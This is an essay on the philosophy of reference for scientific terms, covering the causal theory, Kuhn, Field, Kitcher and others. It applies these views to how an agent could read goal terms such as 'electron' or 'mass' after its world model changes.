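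Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who defend the causal theory, replied that the person who introduces a word must also have a general category in mind, such as "animal". Raatikainen points out that this concedes little to descriptivism, since the category is far too broad to identify anything and later speakers do not need to know it. That breadth also limits the reply, because "animal" prevents the word from covering everything that contains carbon but leaves open whether the word covers all mammals or only tigers.

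P. Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher offered a more precise rule in 2000, which Brigandt (2005) describes in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*. It uses a set of samples, a set of characteristic properties that all the samples share, and a set of foils, which are things that lack at least one of these properties. The extension of the term is then

{x : x has the inner constitution that helps to cause every characteristic property in every sample, and that no foil has}.

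Each foil can rule out some of the wrong kinds. Including a lion among the foils for "tiger", for example, would stop the word from referring to all felines.

Brigandt objects that biologists can disagree about a kind without having chosen different samples or foils. Two structures are homologous if they are in some sense the same structure, like a bat's wing and a human arm, which both derive from the forelimb of a common ancestor. Biologists who compare species use the word only for structures in different species. Some biologists who study how bodies develop also apply it to repeated structures in one animal, such as two vertebrae in the same spine. The early comparative biologists had not set repeated structures aside as foils. Brigandt argues that the two groups use the word differently because they have different aims. The first wants to make inferences from one species to another,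 and the second wants to explain why the same structure keeps developing. If he is right, what people use a word for helps determine what it refers to.

Putnam accepted part of this. He held that two liquids are the same if they agree in important physical properties, and that importance depends on people's interests. McDowell argues that this admission defeats one of Putnam's main aims, to guarantee that scientists keep referring to the same things when their theories change. In the standard theory of fluid flow, for instance, liquid water and steam count as different fluids because they differ in properties such as viscosity, while a chemist groups them together as H₂O. If new theories bring new interests, the properties that count as important may change too.

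This objection is less damaging for a goal term, because what the builders were interested in when they wrote the goal is a settled fact about the past. But that fact concerns their purposes, which a record of the samples they used may not reveal.

### Things nobody can point at

The causal theory seems to work best for things people can see, and Thomson could not point at an electron. Raatikainen replies that pointing is not required, since Kripke allowed baptism by description. Putnam suggested that scientists often introduce a word for a physical quantity by its effects, such as using "electricity" for whatever causes certain observations. Physicists could likewise have introduced a word for whatever makes up cathode rays.

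This revives the standard complaint that a word introduced in this way can hardly fail to refer. The chemists who spoke of phlogiston were observing fires, and oxygen plays a part in burning, so "phlogiston" would have referred to oxygen, which hardly anyone wants to accept.

Raatikainen considers the objection a caricature, because neither Kripke nor Putnam said that a word refers to whatever causes people to use it. He compares "phlogiston" with "Jack the Ripper", which Kripke took to mean roughly whoever committed most of a certain series of murders. If a different person had killed each victim, there would have been no Jack the Ripper. Likewise, if chemists introduced "phlogiston" as a name for the substance that burning things give off, and there is no such substance, the word refers to nothing.

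The reply shows that the causal theory allows for reference failure, but whether a term refers now depends on the wording of the original description. "The substance given off in burning" picks out nothing, while "whatever is responsible for burning" may pick out oxygen. The agent ordered to land on Vulcan would face a similar choice between having no target and heading for the Sun. People who introduce a word rarely say which kind of description they mean, since they expect both to fit the same thing. Partly for this reason, later philosophers developed mixed theories that give causes and descriptions separate roles.

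### Kuhn on attaching words a second time

Kuhn replied to Putnam in *Dubbing and Redubbing* (1990). He agreed that the causal theory comes very close to working for "gold". People in most cultures have applied their word for gold to much the same samples, and a modern chemist can pick out those samples by one property alone, the atomic number 79.

"Water" is a harder case, because in 1750 chemists still largely treated solids, liquids and gases as different kinds of substance, and being liquid was essential to being water. "H₂O" also covers ice and steam, so it does not refer to what "water" referred to then. A chemist can correct this by specifying liquid H₂O, but that uses two properties, and Kuhn asks why there should not be three or four. The causal theory was supposed to spare philosophers from having to decide which properties are essential. Kuhn also objects to the Twin Earth example.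 A substance with such a complicated formula would be too heavy to evaporate at normal temperatures, so explorers who saw it falling as rain should report that something is badly wrong with chemistry, not that "water" has a different meaning there.

Kuhn's main objection concerns words that people cannot learn one at a time. Students learn Newton's terms "force" and "mass" together, with the help of his laws. One student may learn what mass is from the second law of motion (force equals mass times acceleration) and then treat the law of gravity as an experimental finding. Another may do the reverse, learning what mass is from the law of gravity. The two will apply "mass" to the same things and may never notice the difference. But if the Moon's orbit departs from Newton's predictions, the first student can consider changing only the law of gravity, and the second only the second law of motion.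 Two agents trained on different examples could differ in the same way, and pass all the same tests until an observation contradicted their shared model.

If neither change is enough, scientists may have to replace the laws and the words together, which Kuhn calls redubbing. When Newton's mechanics replaced Aristotle's, a spinning wheel became an example of forced motion instead of motion without force, while motion in a straight line at a constant speed changed from forced to force-free. Scientists could not have changed the examples for "force" without also changing those for "mass" and "weight". On Kuhn's view, the original samples have no special authority, and words keep fixed referents only between one redubbing and the next.

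In *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference* (2025), McDowell argues that Kuhn accepted much of the causal theory, although many commentators have treated him as a descriptivist whom it refutes. Kuhn called its analysis of proper names "a great advance" and thought that a similar analysis should apply to kinds. On McDowell's reading, how closely a scientific term resembles a proper name depends on how many other terms it is tied to and how long its dubbing lasts. Pointing once may be enough to teach a person's name, but someone who sees a galvanometer's needle move and hears that the cause is "electric charge" will not be able to apply the term to a thunderstorm. The learner needs further examples, including contrasting ones, because a magnet or gravity can also move the needle.

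Kuhn thought the causal theory worked well for tracing individual bodies, such as Mercury and the Sun, through the Copernican revolution, but not for the kind "planet". Astronomers counted seven planets before Copernicus, including the Sun and the Moon, and six afterward, including the Earth. An agent told to observe Mars would have kept the same target throughout, but one told to observe every planet would have had to change which bodies it observed.

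McDowell concludes that the causal theory does not refute incommensurability by itself. A critic also has to show that no redubbing took place for each disputed term. Raatikainen thinks much less is needed, because scientists can compare rival theories as long as some words, such as those for observable kinds, keep their referents. The two positions are compatible, since Kuhn said he had always meant incommensurability to affect only some terms. The abstract of *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* takes a middle position. It accepts that the reference of such terms can change, but says Kuhn's defenders have not conclusively shown that theory change makes it do so. An agent mainly needs to know whether the referent of its own goal term has changed, and it gains little from knowing that most of its other words have kept theirs.

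### An agent told to maximize the number of electrons

Suppose an agent's world model is the physics of 1930 and its programmers have told it to maximize the number of electrons. In 1932 the physicist Carl Anderson was photographing cosmic ray tracks in a magnetic field when he found a particle that seemed about as light as an electron but curved in the opposite direction. His 1933 paper, "The Positive Electron", proposed the name "positron". In 1935 Robert Millikan, who had measured the electron's charge, published a book with a title that began "Electrons (+ and –)". If the agent had consulted the experts in those years, it would have found the new particle described both as a positron and as a kind of electron.

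A positron has the same mass and spin as an ordinary electron and the same amount of charge, but its charge is positive. An agent could reasonably count only negative electrons or count both kinds, and its choice would affect what it did:

| Event | Change in negative electrons | Change in electrons of either sign |
|---|---|---|
| A gamma ray produces an electron and a positron | +1 | +2 |
| A neutron decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino | +1 | +1 |
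| A nucleus emits a positron | 0 | +1 |
| An electron and a positron annihilate each other | −1 | −2 |

The agent might have a choice of two machines to build, and a way to store positrons safely away from electrons. The first machine uses gamma rays to make three electron-positron pairs per second. The second produces four neutron decays per second, which yield one electron each. The second machine is better if only negative electrons count, since it makes four per second rather than three, but the first is better if positrons count too, since it then makes six.

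The causal history of the word "electron" does not settle whether it covers positrons. The chain from the programmers back to Thomson leads to samples that were all negative, but those samples belong to both the narrower kind and the wider one. If the chain goes back to Stoney, it leads to a unit of charge that could have either sign. Stanford and Kitcher's rule gives an answer only after somebody has chosen the characteristic properties. If one of them is that the rays bend toward a positively charged plate, negative charge is part of the cause and positrons do not count. If the properties include only how sharply a magnet bends the rays, and not the direction, the mass and the amount of charge are enough and positrons qualify. The foils available in 1897 do not help decide between these readings, because hydrogen ions differ from electrons in both mass and sign.

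Lewis's method works better here. The physics of 1930 included the statement that electrons are negatively charged, which is true of ordinary electrons but not of positrons. A causal theorist can answer that this statement may have been a mistake about electrons. Europeans once believed that all swans were white, and when they found black ones in Australia, they concluded that some swans are black, not that the birds weren't swans. The agent has to decide whether positrons are electrons with an unexpected property, as black swans are swans, or a different kind of thing that resembles electrons, as XYZ resembles water.

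The problem came up again in 1936, when Anderson and Seth Neddermeyer found evidence of the particle now called the muon, which can have the same charge as an electron but is about 207 times as heavy. Some physicists called it a heavy electron. An agent that ignored differences in mass would have had to count muons too, although they last only about two millionths of a second on average.

Physicists today normally use "electron" for the negative particle alone, but they settled on that usage for their own convenience after the programmers had written the goal. The agent would do better to find out what the programmers wanted the electrons for than to adopt the physicists' usage. If they wanted to charge a metal sphere negatively, positrons would be worse than useless, because each one that reached the sphere would destroy an electron. If they wanted light charged particles for collision experiments,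 positrons might do just as well.

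## Two candidates for one word: Field on "mass", from 1973

Whether "electron" covers positrons depends on how wide a kind the word picks out. "Mass" poses a different problem, because its two candidates in relativity, relativistic mass and rest mass, have different values for every moving body. Kuhn concluded that Newton's mass and Einstein's were different things, whereas Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that Newton's word had referred partly to both candidates. On Field's view, a goal that mentions mass ranks some of an agent's options but leaves others unranked.

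### Proper mass and relativistic mass

A body's proper mass m, or rest mass, stays the same however fast the body moves. Its relativistic mass is

m/√(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. Physicists write γ for the factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²), so the relativistic mass is γm. The two masses are equal for a body at rest, and at the speed of a passenger jet they differ by less than one part in a trillion. At 0.6c, however, γ is 1.25, and a body with a proper mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg.

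In Newton's mechanics, a single quantity obeys all four of the principles below. In relativity, neither candidate does.

| Newtonian principle | Proper mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed | true | false |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true |
| The bodies in a collision have the same total mass before and after | false | true |
| Force is mass times acceleration | false | true only if the force is at right angles to the motion |

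*On the Ontology of Particle Mass and Energy in Special Relativity* (Coffey 2021) describes a collision that illustrates the third principle. Two bodies of proper mass m meet head-on at equal speeds and stick together, leaving one body at rest with a proper mass of 2γm. If each body has a proper mass of 1 kg and moves at 0.6c, the total proper mass is 2 kg before the collision and 2.5 kg after it, while the total relativistic mass is 2.5 kg both before and after. The total proper mass can also fall, as when a nucleus of tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, decays into particles with slightly less proper mass in total.

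The fourth principle involves another quantity. The force needed for a given acceleration is proportional to γm when it acts at right angles to the motion, but to γ³m when it acts along the motion. According to Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass*, Einstein defined separate "transverse" and "longitudinal" masses in 1905 but later avoided the concept of relativistic mass.

### Why no fact settles what Newton meant

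Much of what Newton said about mass is true whichever quantity he meant. Ryan quotes two of Field's examples. The first is a report, made after weighing an object on a pan balance, that its mass is between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms. The second is the claim that speeding up a body uniformly from one given velocity to another takes more force if the body has more mass.

Other Newtonian claims do distinguish between the candidates, but they favor different ones. Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity, which suggests relativistic mass, and also that a body's mass does not change, which suggests proper mass. Field found no basis for treating one claim as decisive and the other as a mistake. He concluded that there was no fact of the matter about which quantity Newton was referring to.

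The earlier accounts of reference do not obviously settle which quantity "mass" referred to. Lewis's method would require somebody to decide which parts of Newton's theory count for more, because proper mass and relativistic mass each satisfy part of it. The causal theory does not help either, because every object that people weighed had both. It would also be odd to say that the word referred to nothing, because the report about the pan balance was surely true.

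Field calls the relation between Newton's word and each quantity partial denotation. A term partially denotes each of several things when nothing settles which one it refers to. Michael Devitt later built the idea into the causal theory of reference. As Ryan explains Devitt's version, a term partially refers to two things if the network of uses behind it traces back to both. An agent's symbol could easily refer partially to two properties if the agent learned it from examples in which they always occurred together.

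Partial denotation is different from ambiguity. A modern physicist might use "mass" for proper mass in one lecture and for relativistic mass in the next. The word is then ambiguous, but it has one definite referent on each occasion, and a listener can ask which. On Field's view, asking Newton would not have helped, because each of Newton's uses had the same two candidate referents and he could not have told them apart.

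### Truth on every reading

A word without a definite referent can still occur in sentences that are definitely true. Let D be the set of things that a term partially denotes. Field's rule is that a sentence containing the term is true if it is true on every choice of referent from D, and false if it is false on every choice. If the choices give different results, it is neither. Three of Newton's claims show how the rule works:

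| Claim | If "mass" is proper mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mass of this object is between 1.21 and 1.22 kg | true | true | true |
| Mass does not depend on speed | true | false | neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass does not depend on speed | false | false | false |

"Mass" must have the same referent throughout a sentence. Otherwise the last claim would be true, because "mass" could refer to relativistic mass in its first half and proper mass in its second.

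The last claim is also false, even though neither half is false on its own. So an order that combines two conditions can be definitely impossible to carry out, even though no fact settles which condition the agent would break.

Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, gives an older example. Before Newton, people did not distinguish an object's mass from its weight, which is the pull of gravity on it. They used "heavier than" almost entirely for things on the Earth's surface, where the object with more mass also has more weight. A 3 kg rock on the Moon, however, has more mass than a 1 kg rock on the Earth but only about half the weight. On Field's view, no fact settles whether the Moon rock was heavier in the old sense. If both rocks are on the Earth, the 3 kg rock is definitely heavier.

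The choice of a referent for one word can also restrict the choice for another. Field imagines a community that discovered complex numbers independently and invented its own two symbols for the square roots of −1. No fact determines which symbol corresponds to our i, but if one does, the other must correspond to −i. "Mass" and "density" are similarly linked, since density is mass per unit of volume. An agent with a goal about both should use the same kind of mass, proper or relativistic, for each.

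### How a later word refines an earlier one

When scientists discover that a word had several candidate referents, they can introduce new words to separate them. Field called this refinement. In the simplest case, scientists keep the word, but it now partially denotes only some of what it partially denoted before. "Proper mass" and "relativistic mass" are a double refinement, because each denotes one of the two quantities that Newton's "mass" partially denoted.

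Field's two examples form a series. "Heavier than" had three candidates, counting weight and both kinds of mass. Newton separated mass from weight, which left two, and Einstein separated the two kinds of mass, which left one. A claim that was true on all three candidates stays true as they are narrowed down. Refinement can therefore settle an open question, but it can't reverse an answer that was true on every candidate. If an agent acts only on comparisons that are true on every candidate, a later refinement will not show that it was wrong.

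This guarantee assumes that the agent has the full list of candidates. Field argues that present scientific terms are probably indeterminate too, in ways that nobody can yet describe. His example is the Ricci tensor, a quantity in Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists generally expect a future quantum theory to replace it at very small scales, but they don't know what the replacement will be. The agent may likewise have a goal term with two candidates that its current model does not distinguish.

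Ryan endorses David Papineau's 1979 objection to Field. Field uses the terms "proper mass" and "relativistic mass" to judge Newton's claims. Papineau argued that if these terms are also indeterminate, Field has no reason to count any of Newton's claims as definitely true. Ryan adds that Devitt, who thinks scientific terms typically refer only partially, would have to stop counting a great many scientific statements as definitely true.

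The objection seems too strong. A claim can be definitely true without fully determinate terms, as long as it is true on every candidate reading. If future physicists divide proper mass into five quantities, and all five lie between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms for the object on the pan balance, the old report remains true. More precise claims are less likely to be true on every reading. If the object is at rest on the Earth, its relativistic mass relative to the Sun exceeds its proper mass by about six millionths of a gram, so a report accurate to a billionth of a gram could be true on one reading and false on the other.

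### Earman and Fine's case for a definite referent

In "Against Indeterminacy" (1977), John Earman and Arthur Fine replied that Newton had referred to proper mass. They also denied that "mass" is ambiguous in modern physics, since they thought it now refers only to proper mass. According to Ryan, they accepted that a term could refer partially to two things but denied that Newton's "mass" did.

There is a good case for their view of modern usage. Einstein wrote, in Petkov's translation, that it is "not proper" to speak of the relativistic mass of a moving body, because it cannot be clearly defined, and that it is better to use only rest mass. The passage's exact meaning is disputed. Petkov disagrees with a common translation and thinks Einstein's next sentence adds a remark about momentum and energy rather than offering them as a replacement. Even if their view is right, modern usage is weak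 evidence of what earlier speakers meant, as with "electron".

A better argument depends on what kind of property Newton was trying to describe. Coffey reports a widely held view that a basic physical property must have the same value for all observers in uniform motion. A measuring rod, for example, has different lengths for different observers, so its length is not basic. Relativistic mass fails the same test because it depends on a body's speed, which also differs between observers. If Newton meant "mass" to name a basic property of bodies, only proper mass qualifies.

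Newton's own definition makes the question less clear. Lange's *The Most Famous Equation* (2001) notes that classical physics often describes a body's mass as its "quantity of matter". This sounds like something that acceleration should not alter, but people also expect the quantity of matter in a whole to be the sum of the quantities in its parts, and proper masses do not always add up this way. Coffey considers eight particles, each of proper mass m, flying outward from one point at equal speeds. Together they have a proper mass of 8γm, although no particle has collided or changed. The idea that mass measures how strongly a body resists changes to its motion came later, from Leonhard Euler's work in the eighteenth century.

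Earman and Fine's position becomes stronger if "velocity" can be reinterpreted along with "mass". Relativity gives a body's momentum as γmv, and γ can be grouped with either the mass or the velocity. Suppose a body of proper mass 1 kg moves at 0.6c past a laboratory. In one second of laboratory time it covers 0.6 light-seconds, but a clock traveling with it advances by only 0.8 seconds, so it covers 0.75 light-seconds per second of its own time. Multiplying the proper mass of 1 kg by 0.75 gives the same momentum as multiplying the relativistic mass of 1.25 kg by 0.6. If "velocity" means distance per second of the body's own time, proper mass satisfies both principles that Field thought no single quantity could satisfy.

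Newtonians timed planets and projectiles with clocks on the ground, which favors the ordinary meaning of "velocity". But they believed that all clocks agree, so they had no reason to distinguish the two velocities, and the indeterminacy may only have moved from "mass" to "velocity". In 2000 Field still wrote that Einstein had in effect discovered an indeterminacy in "more massive than", between having more rest mass and having more momentum per unit of velocity.

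Michael Friedman, another philosopher of physics, proposed a way for some Newtonian words to have definite referents without favoring one candidate everywhere. In relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about whether two distant events happen at the same time. Friedman suggested that "simultaneous" therefore works like "here", which refers to different places depending on where the speaker is. On his view, when a Newtonian physicist used the word in a laboratory, it referred to simultaneity for observers at rest in that laboratory. If neither the sentence nor the setting supplied a frame of reference (a state of motion from which to measure), the word referred to nothing.

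Friedman's approach requires something in the context to determine whether "mass" means proper or relativistic mass. A laboratory supplies a frame of reference, but that does not settle which is meant. His suggestion is still useful for relativistic mass, which has a definite value only relative to a frame. Philip Kitcher had more general doubts about partial denotation. Ryan notes that in 1978 Kitcher could not find a convincing case in the history of science that required it, although he and P. Kyle Stanford gave one in 2000.

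### Maximizing the mass in a box

Suppose that programmers who know only Newtonian physics tell an agent to maximize the sum of the masses of the bodies in a box. The box holds one body with a mass of 1 kg, which is at rest. The agent then learns relativity. It can add another body of 0.1 kg at rest (option A), speed up the original body to 0.6c inside the box (option B), or add another body of 0.3 kg at rest (option C). Measured in the frame of the box, the results are:

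| Option | Sum of proper masses | Sum of relativistic masses |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.0 kg | 1.0 kg |
| A: add 0.1 kg at rest | 1.1 kg | 1.1 kg |
| B: speed up the 1 kg to 0.6c | 1.0 kg | 1.25 kg |
| C: add 0.3 kg at rest | 1.3 kg | 1.3 kg |

Option C is best on both readings of "mass", so the agent should choose it and does not need to know which one the programmers meant. If C is unavailable, A is better for proper mass and B for relativistic mass, and no fact settles which is better for "mass". The choice matters because option B would take as much energy as exploding several megatons of TNT.

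The agent also has to measure mass in the box's reference frame. Otherwise it could leave the box untouched, board a spacecraft passing the box at 0.6c, and count the body's relativistic mass of 1.25 kg relative to the spacecraft as an increase of a quarter. The programmers would be unlikely to accept this. Following Friedman, the agent could treat the box as the setting that supplies the frame.

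The goal refers to the sum of the bodies' masses. If the programmers had written "the mass of the box's contents" instead, they would have thought that they were giving the same order. In relativity, the contents as a whole have an invariant mass,

M = √(E² − p²c²)/c²,

where E is their total energy and p is their total momentum. All observers in uniform motion agree on this value, but it need not equal either sum. It depends on how the parts of the contents move relative to one another, as the following cases show:

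| How the 1 kg moves | Sum of proper masses | Sum of relativistic masses | Invariant mass of the contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one piece at 0.6c | 1.0 kg | 1.25 kg | 1.0 kg |
| Half at 0.6c, the other half at rest | 1.0 kg | 1.125 kg | about 1.06 kg |
| Two halves at 0.6c in opposite directions | 1.0 kg | 1.25 kg | 1.25 kg |

Under the second wording, an agent could do better by cutting the body in half and sending the halves in opposite directions than by moving it whole. The programmers could not have learned from Newtonian physics that their choice of wording mattered.

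### Choosing when the readings disagree

Field's account gives the agent a partial ranking that leaves some pairs of options unordered. It has no rule for choosing between the options in such a pair, because Field wanted to explain how Newton could have said true things, not how anyone should act.

A cautious agent might act only on rankings that all the candidates support, and never choose an option if another was better under all of them. In the example, this rules out doing nothing even though options A and B are unranked, since A is better than doing nothing for both kinds of mass. The agent could ask its programmers whether they preferred A or B, but if they were unavailable it would still have to pick one.

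The agent should not treat an unranked pair as a tie. If A and B were equally good, adding another 10 grams to A would make it better than B. But the improved A, with 1.11 kg on both readings, is still worse than B if "mass" means relativistic mass. An agent that swapped freely between unranked options could trade the improved A for B, and then B for the original A. It would end up with something definitely worse than it started with, although neither swap was definitely a mistake. To avoid this, it has to remember the options it has already given up.

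An agent could also limit its actions to the conditions in which the old theory worked well. This would adapt a proposal about reference from Rivat's *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, which is to judge whether a theoretical term refers by asking whether its referent can be specified within the range in which the theory is accurate. If the agent tolerated a difference of 1 percent between the two masses, it could move bodies at up to about 0.14c, which would exclude option B and leave option A. The limit would also exclude some options that are better on every reading, such as adding 0.3 kg and then speeding everything up to 0.6c, and someone would still have to choose the tolerance.

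Weighting the candidates always produces a ranking. If relativistic mass has weight w and proper mass has weight 1 − w, option A scores 1.1 for any value of w, while option B scores 1.0 + 0.25w. Option B therefore ranks above option A only if w is more than 0.4. Option C scores 1.3 and beats both whatever the weights are, so this method gives the same ranking as the cautious one wherever all the readings give the same ranking.

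Equal weights are less neutral than they appear, because the agent's choice can depend on how many candidates it happens to list. With w at one half, option B beats option A by 1.125 to 1.1. But if the goal concerns the mass of the box's contents, the invariant mass is a third candidate, and its value is 1.0 kg for a body moving in one piece. Giving each candidate a weight of one third lowers B's score to about 1.08, so A wins.

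If Field is right that no hidden fact settles which quantity the word denoted, the agent cannot treat the weights as probabilities that the programmers meant one quantity or the other. Treating them that way would make sense on Timothy Williamson's view that even vague words have exact boundaries which nobody can know. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field finds this view "beyond belief". He accepts that there can be facts nobody will ever know, such as certain details of the inside of a black hole, but he thinks that what the old word "heavier" referred to is not a hidden fact of this kind.

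But the agent can be uncertain about what its programmers would choose if someone explained relativity to them. If they wanted the mass in the box as raw material, they would probably choose proper mass, since speeding up a body does not add any iron or water. If they were designing the supports for a sealed box, they might care about everything that contributes to its weight, including the energy of moving parts. Evidence about their purposes could justify giving one quantity a probability of 0.2 or 0.9, although the programmers might also reject both quantities or disagree among themselves.

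Even good evidence of this kind does not determine how the agent should allow for mistakes. Suppose it can choose only A or B and wants to be cautious. If it picks the option with the better worst case, it chooses A, which guarantees 1.1 kg, while B guarantees 1.0 kg. If it tries to minimize how far it could fall short of the best available result, it chooses B, because A could fall short by 0.15 kg and B by only 0.1 kg.

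Weighting the two candidates is easier here than for many goals, because both are measured in kilograms. By contrast, an agent told to collect the heaviest rocks, in the old sense of "heavy", would have to combine kilograms of mass with newtons of weight. Its programmers would first need to decide how many newtons were worth as much as one kilogram.

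## One word, different referents on different occasions: Kitcher on "phlogiston", from 1978

Field thought that "mass" had the same two candidate referents every time a Newtonian used it. Philip Kitcher doubted that the history of science contained any such case. In 1978 he proposed that a word can refer to different things on different occasions. His main example was "dephlogisticated air", a term from the phlogiston theory of burning. He thought it referred to oxygen in some sentences and to nothing in others, even when the same chemist wrote both. This raises a new difficulty for goals, because an agent may store a goal term once and then use it thousands of times.

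### Burning as the release of phlogiston

Blumenthal and Ladyman (2017), in *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791*, trace the noun "phlogiston" to the German chemist Georg Stahl. Stahl thought that wood releases phlogiston into the air when it burns, leaving ash, and that metal does the same when heated, leaving a powder called a calx. He had some experimental support, since he could turn the ash that formed on molten tin back into tin by stirring in a little oil or animal fat, which he thought restored the lost phlogiston. He also supposed that air can hold only a limited amount of phlogiston, which explained why a candle in a closed jar goes out.

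In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned unusually well. After several wrong guesses, he decided that the gas was air without its usual phlogiston and called it dephlogisticated air. In France, Antoine Lavoisier reversed the explanation. He held that a burning substance takes something out of the air, which he named oxygen, and that the red calx gives off oxygen when heated.

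| Procedure | Phlogiston theory | Modern chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Heat a metal in air | The metal gives off phlogiston, leaving its calx | The metal combines with oxygen to form an oxide |
| Heat the red calx of mercury | The calx takes phlogiston from the air, leaving mercury and dephlogisticated air | Mercury oxide breaks up into mercury and oxygen |
| Pour acid on a metal | The reaction yields "inflammable air" | The reaction yields hydrogen |

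Weight was a problem for the phlogiston theory. In modern figures, 100 grams of the red calx yield about 92.6 grams of mercury and 7.4 grams of oxygen. According to the theory, the calx gains phlogiston when it turns into metal, yet the metal weighs less than the calx. In 1764 the French chemist Chardenon suggested that phlogiston makes things lighter, and a critic replied that this would set every believer in universal gravitation against him. Kitcher later argued that the phlogiston theories could not account for the new evidence of the 1780s. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* considers his argument the best anyone has made for that view.

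### The puzzle about "dephlogisticated air"

Kitcher (1978), in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change*, starts from Stahl's definition of phlogiston as the substance that all burning things give off. No such substance exists, so the word refers to nothing. "Dephlogisticated air" is short for air with all its phlogiston removed, so it also seems to refer to nothing, like "the result of removing the philosopher's stone from air".

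Priestley reported that mice had lived in dephlogisticated air, and that after he breathed it himself his chest felt light and easy for some time. If "dephlogisticated air" referred to nothing, this report was about nothing, although Priestley had plainly breathed oxygen. Henry Cavendish exploded dephlogisticated air with inflammable air and obtained what seemed to be pure water, as a modern chemist would expect from oxygen and hydrogen.

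If "dephlogisticated air" always referred to oxygen, these reports would be true, even though Priestley and Cavendish stated them in the language of a false theory. But some of Priestley's reasoning would then be hard to follow. He believed that the calx absorbs phlogiston from the air when it turns into mercury, and inferred that the remaining air must be dephlogisticated. This inference makes sense if he was talking about air that had lost its phlogiston, but nothing he believed about the calx supports it if he was talking about oxygen.

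### Reference one use at a time

Philosophers call a word a type and each spoken or written instance of it a token. Kitcher's solution was to assign referents to tokens. He illustrated this with an invented millionaire, Eustacia Evergreen, who hires an impostor to lead her public life in a new town. When a neighbor promises to introduce a guest to the famous Eustacia Evergreen, he refers to the millionaire. When another neighbor says that Eustacia has invited them to go skiing, he refers to the impostor. Neither neighbor knows that there are two women.

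Every token that refers does so through what Kitcher calls its initiating event. Like Kripke's baptisms, these events can involve either contact with a thing, such as the gas in Priestley's vessel, or a description, such as Stahl's definition. To find the initiating event, a historian asks which hypothesis about the referent best explains why the speaker produced the token. Kitcher adds what the philosopher Richard Grandy called the principle of humanity, which tells interpreters to assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected with each other and with the world in much the same way as their own. The results for Priestley include the following:

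| What Priestley said | Initiating event | Referent of the term |
|---|---|---|
| The new gas is dephlogisticated air | Stahl's definition | nothing |
| Breathing dephlogisticated air made his chest feel light | Priestley's contact with the gas | oxygen |
| Phlogiston has certain properties (written after he had decided that inflammable air was phlogiston) | Contact with inflammable air | hydrogen |

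The first statement was a mistake, but it attached an old name to a new gas, which made the second kind of use possible. A term's reference potential is the set of initiating events that normally determine what a community's uses of it refer to. By the late 1770s, the reference potential of "dephlogisticated air" included both Stahl's definition and encounters with the gas from the red calx. Kitcher calls such a term theory-laden because its users assume that all these events connect it to the same thing.

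Chemists who shared the assumption could still understand one another. A listener might take Priestley to mean air without phlogiston when he was referring to the gas in the vessel, but Priestley would have made the same mistake about his own words. He could not have avoided the risk by inventing a new name, because if he had heated a second batch of calx and used the name again, he would have been assuming that both batches gave off the same gas.

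On this account, Kuhn and Feyerabend are partly right. No modern term has the same reference potential as "dephlogisticated air", so no single translation works everywhere. But Lavoisier could work out what Priestley was referring to in each sentence, and the two sides could identify where they disagreed. A reference potential can also change completely without a sudden break, if scientists add new initiating events before dropping the old ones.

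### What geneticists called a gene

Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, applies the account to "gene", a word that scientists kept. He holds that geneticists were always referring to pieces of chromosome when they used it, even those who denied that genes were pieces of chromosome. However, they had different ways of deciding where one gene ended and the next began.

In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant was studying white and eosin, two mutations that change a fruit fly's eye color. Paired chromosomes can exchange segments, which often separates mutations that lie at different places. Sturtevant concluded that white and eosin were versions of the same gene, though with enough flies he would probably have seen them separate. Kitcher argues that Sturtevant was using "gene" for a segment that never breaks internally, so his claim was false. When later geneticists cited white and eosin as an example of variation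 within one gene, their use of the word went back to his experiment, and they were referring to a longer segment that contained both mutations. Sturtevant's mistake had enlarged the reference potential of "gene", as Priestley's mistake had enlarged that of "dephlogisticated air".

In the 1950s Seymour Benzer introduced a more precise test. Suppose an organism has two mutations on a pair of chromosomes. If both are on the same chromosome, the other is undamaged and the organism can develop normally. If there is one on each chromosome and the organism is abnormal, neither chromosome has a working copy, so the two mutations must lie in the same functional unit. Benzer called this unit a cistron. His test preserved many earlier uses of "gene" but ruled out defining a gene as a segment that never breaks internally.

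Molecular biologists later defined genes as segments that code for particular polypeptides (the chains that make up proteins), and these segments do not always coincide with cistrons. Kitcher thinks scientists can respond to such an ambiguity by dropping some uses or by keeping them all and making clear which one applies. The right response for an agent depends on its task. An agent that must copy all the genes in a cell can copy the chromosomes whole and ignore the ambiguity, but one that must count the genes needs to know which definition to use.

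### Whether anyone can sort the uses

The philosopher Christina McLeish argues that there is no way to separate the uses that refer from those that do not, a task she calls the discrimination problem. Kitcher might say that a use refers because modern readers can recognize oxygen in Priestley's report. But then Priestley's success in referring would depend on what is in other people's minds, which violates the principle of humanity. Physical contact with the gas does not settle the reference either, because a vessel of oxygen is also a vessel of gas and of something breathable (the qua problem). The remaining option is to ask what Priestley would have said if he had learned that there was no phlogiston. McLeish doubts that this question has an answer, and sees no reason why an answer would settle what he was actually referring to.

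Priestley often said that a calx absorbs phlogiston from the air when it turns into metal, and that the dephlogisticated air which remains is better than ordinary air. The first part of this claim points to Stahl's definition and the last part to the gas in the vessel, but "dephlogisticated air" occurs only once. It seems arbitrary to say that this token referred to oxygen, or that it referred to nothing. Building on Field, McLeish later suggested that such terms partially referred and partially failed to refer, which fits Priestley's claim better.

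Brigandt's *An Alternative to Kitcher's Theory of Conceptual Progress* (2005) reports a similar objection by Stathis Psillos. Priestley meant to refer both to the gas in front of him and to whatever fitted his description of it. Since he thought these were the same, neither intention was dominant, and he would have said the same things whichever intention a historian attributed to him. Brigandt adds that Kitcher has no criterion for telling which statements fix a term's referent and which only make claims about it. When Beadle said that each gene produces an enzyme, he may have been making a claim about things that "gene" already referred to.

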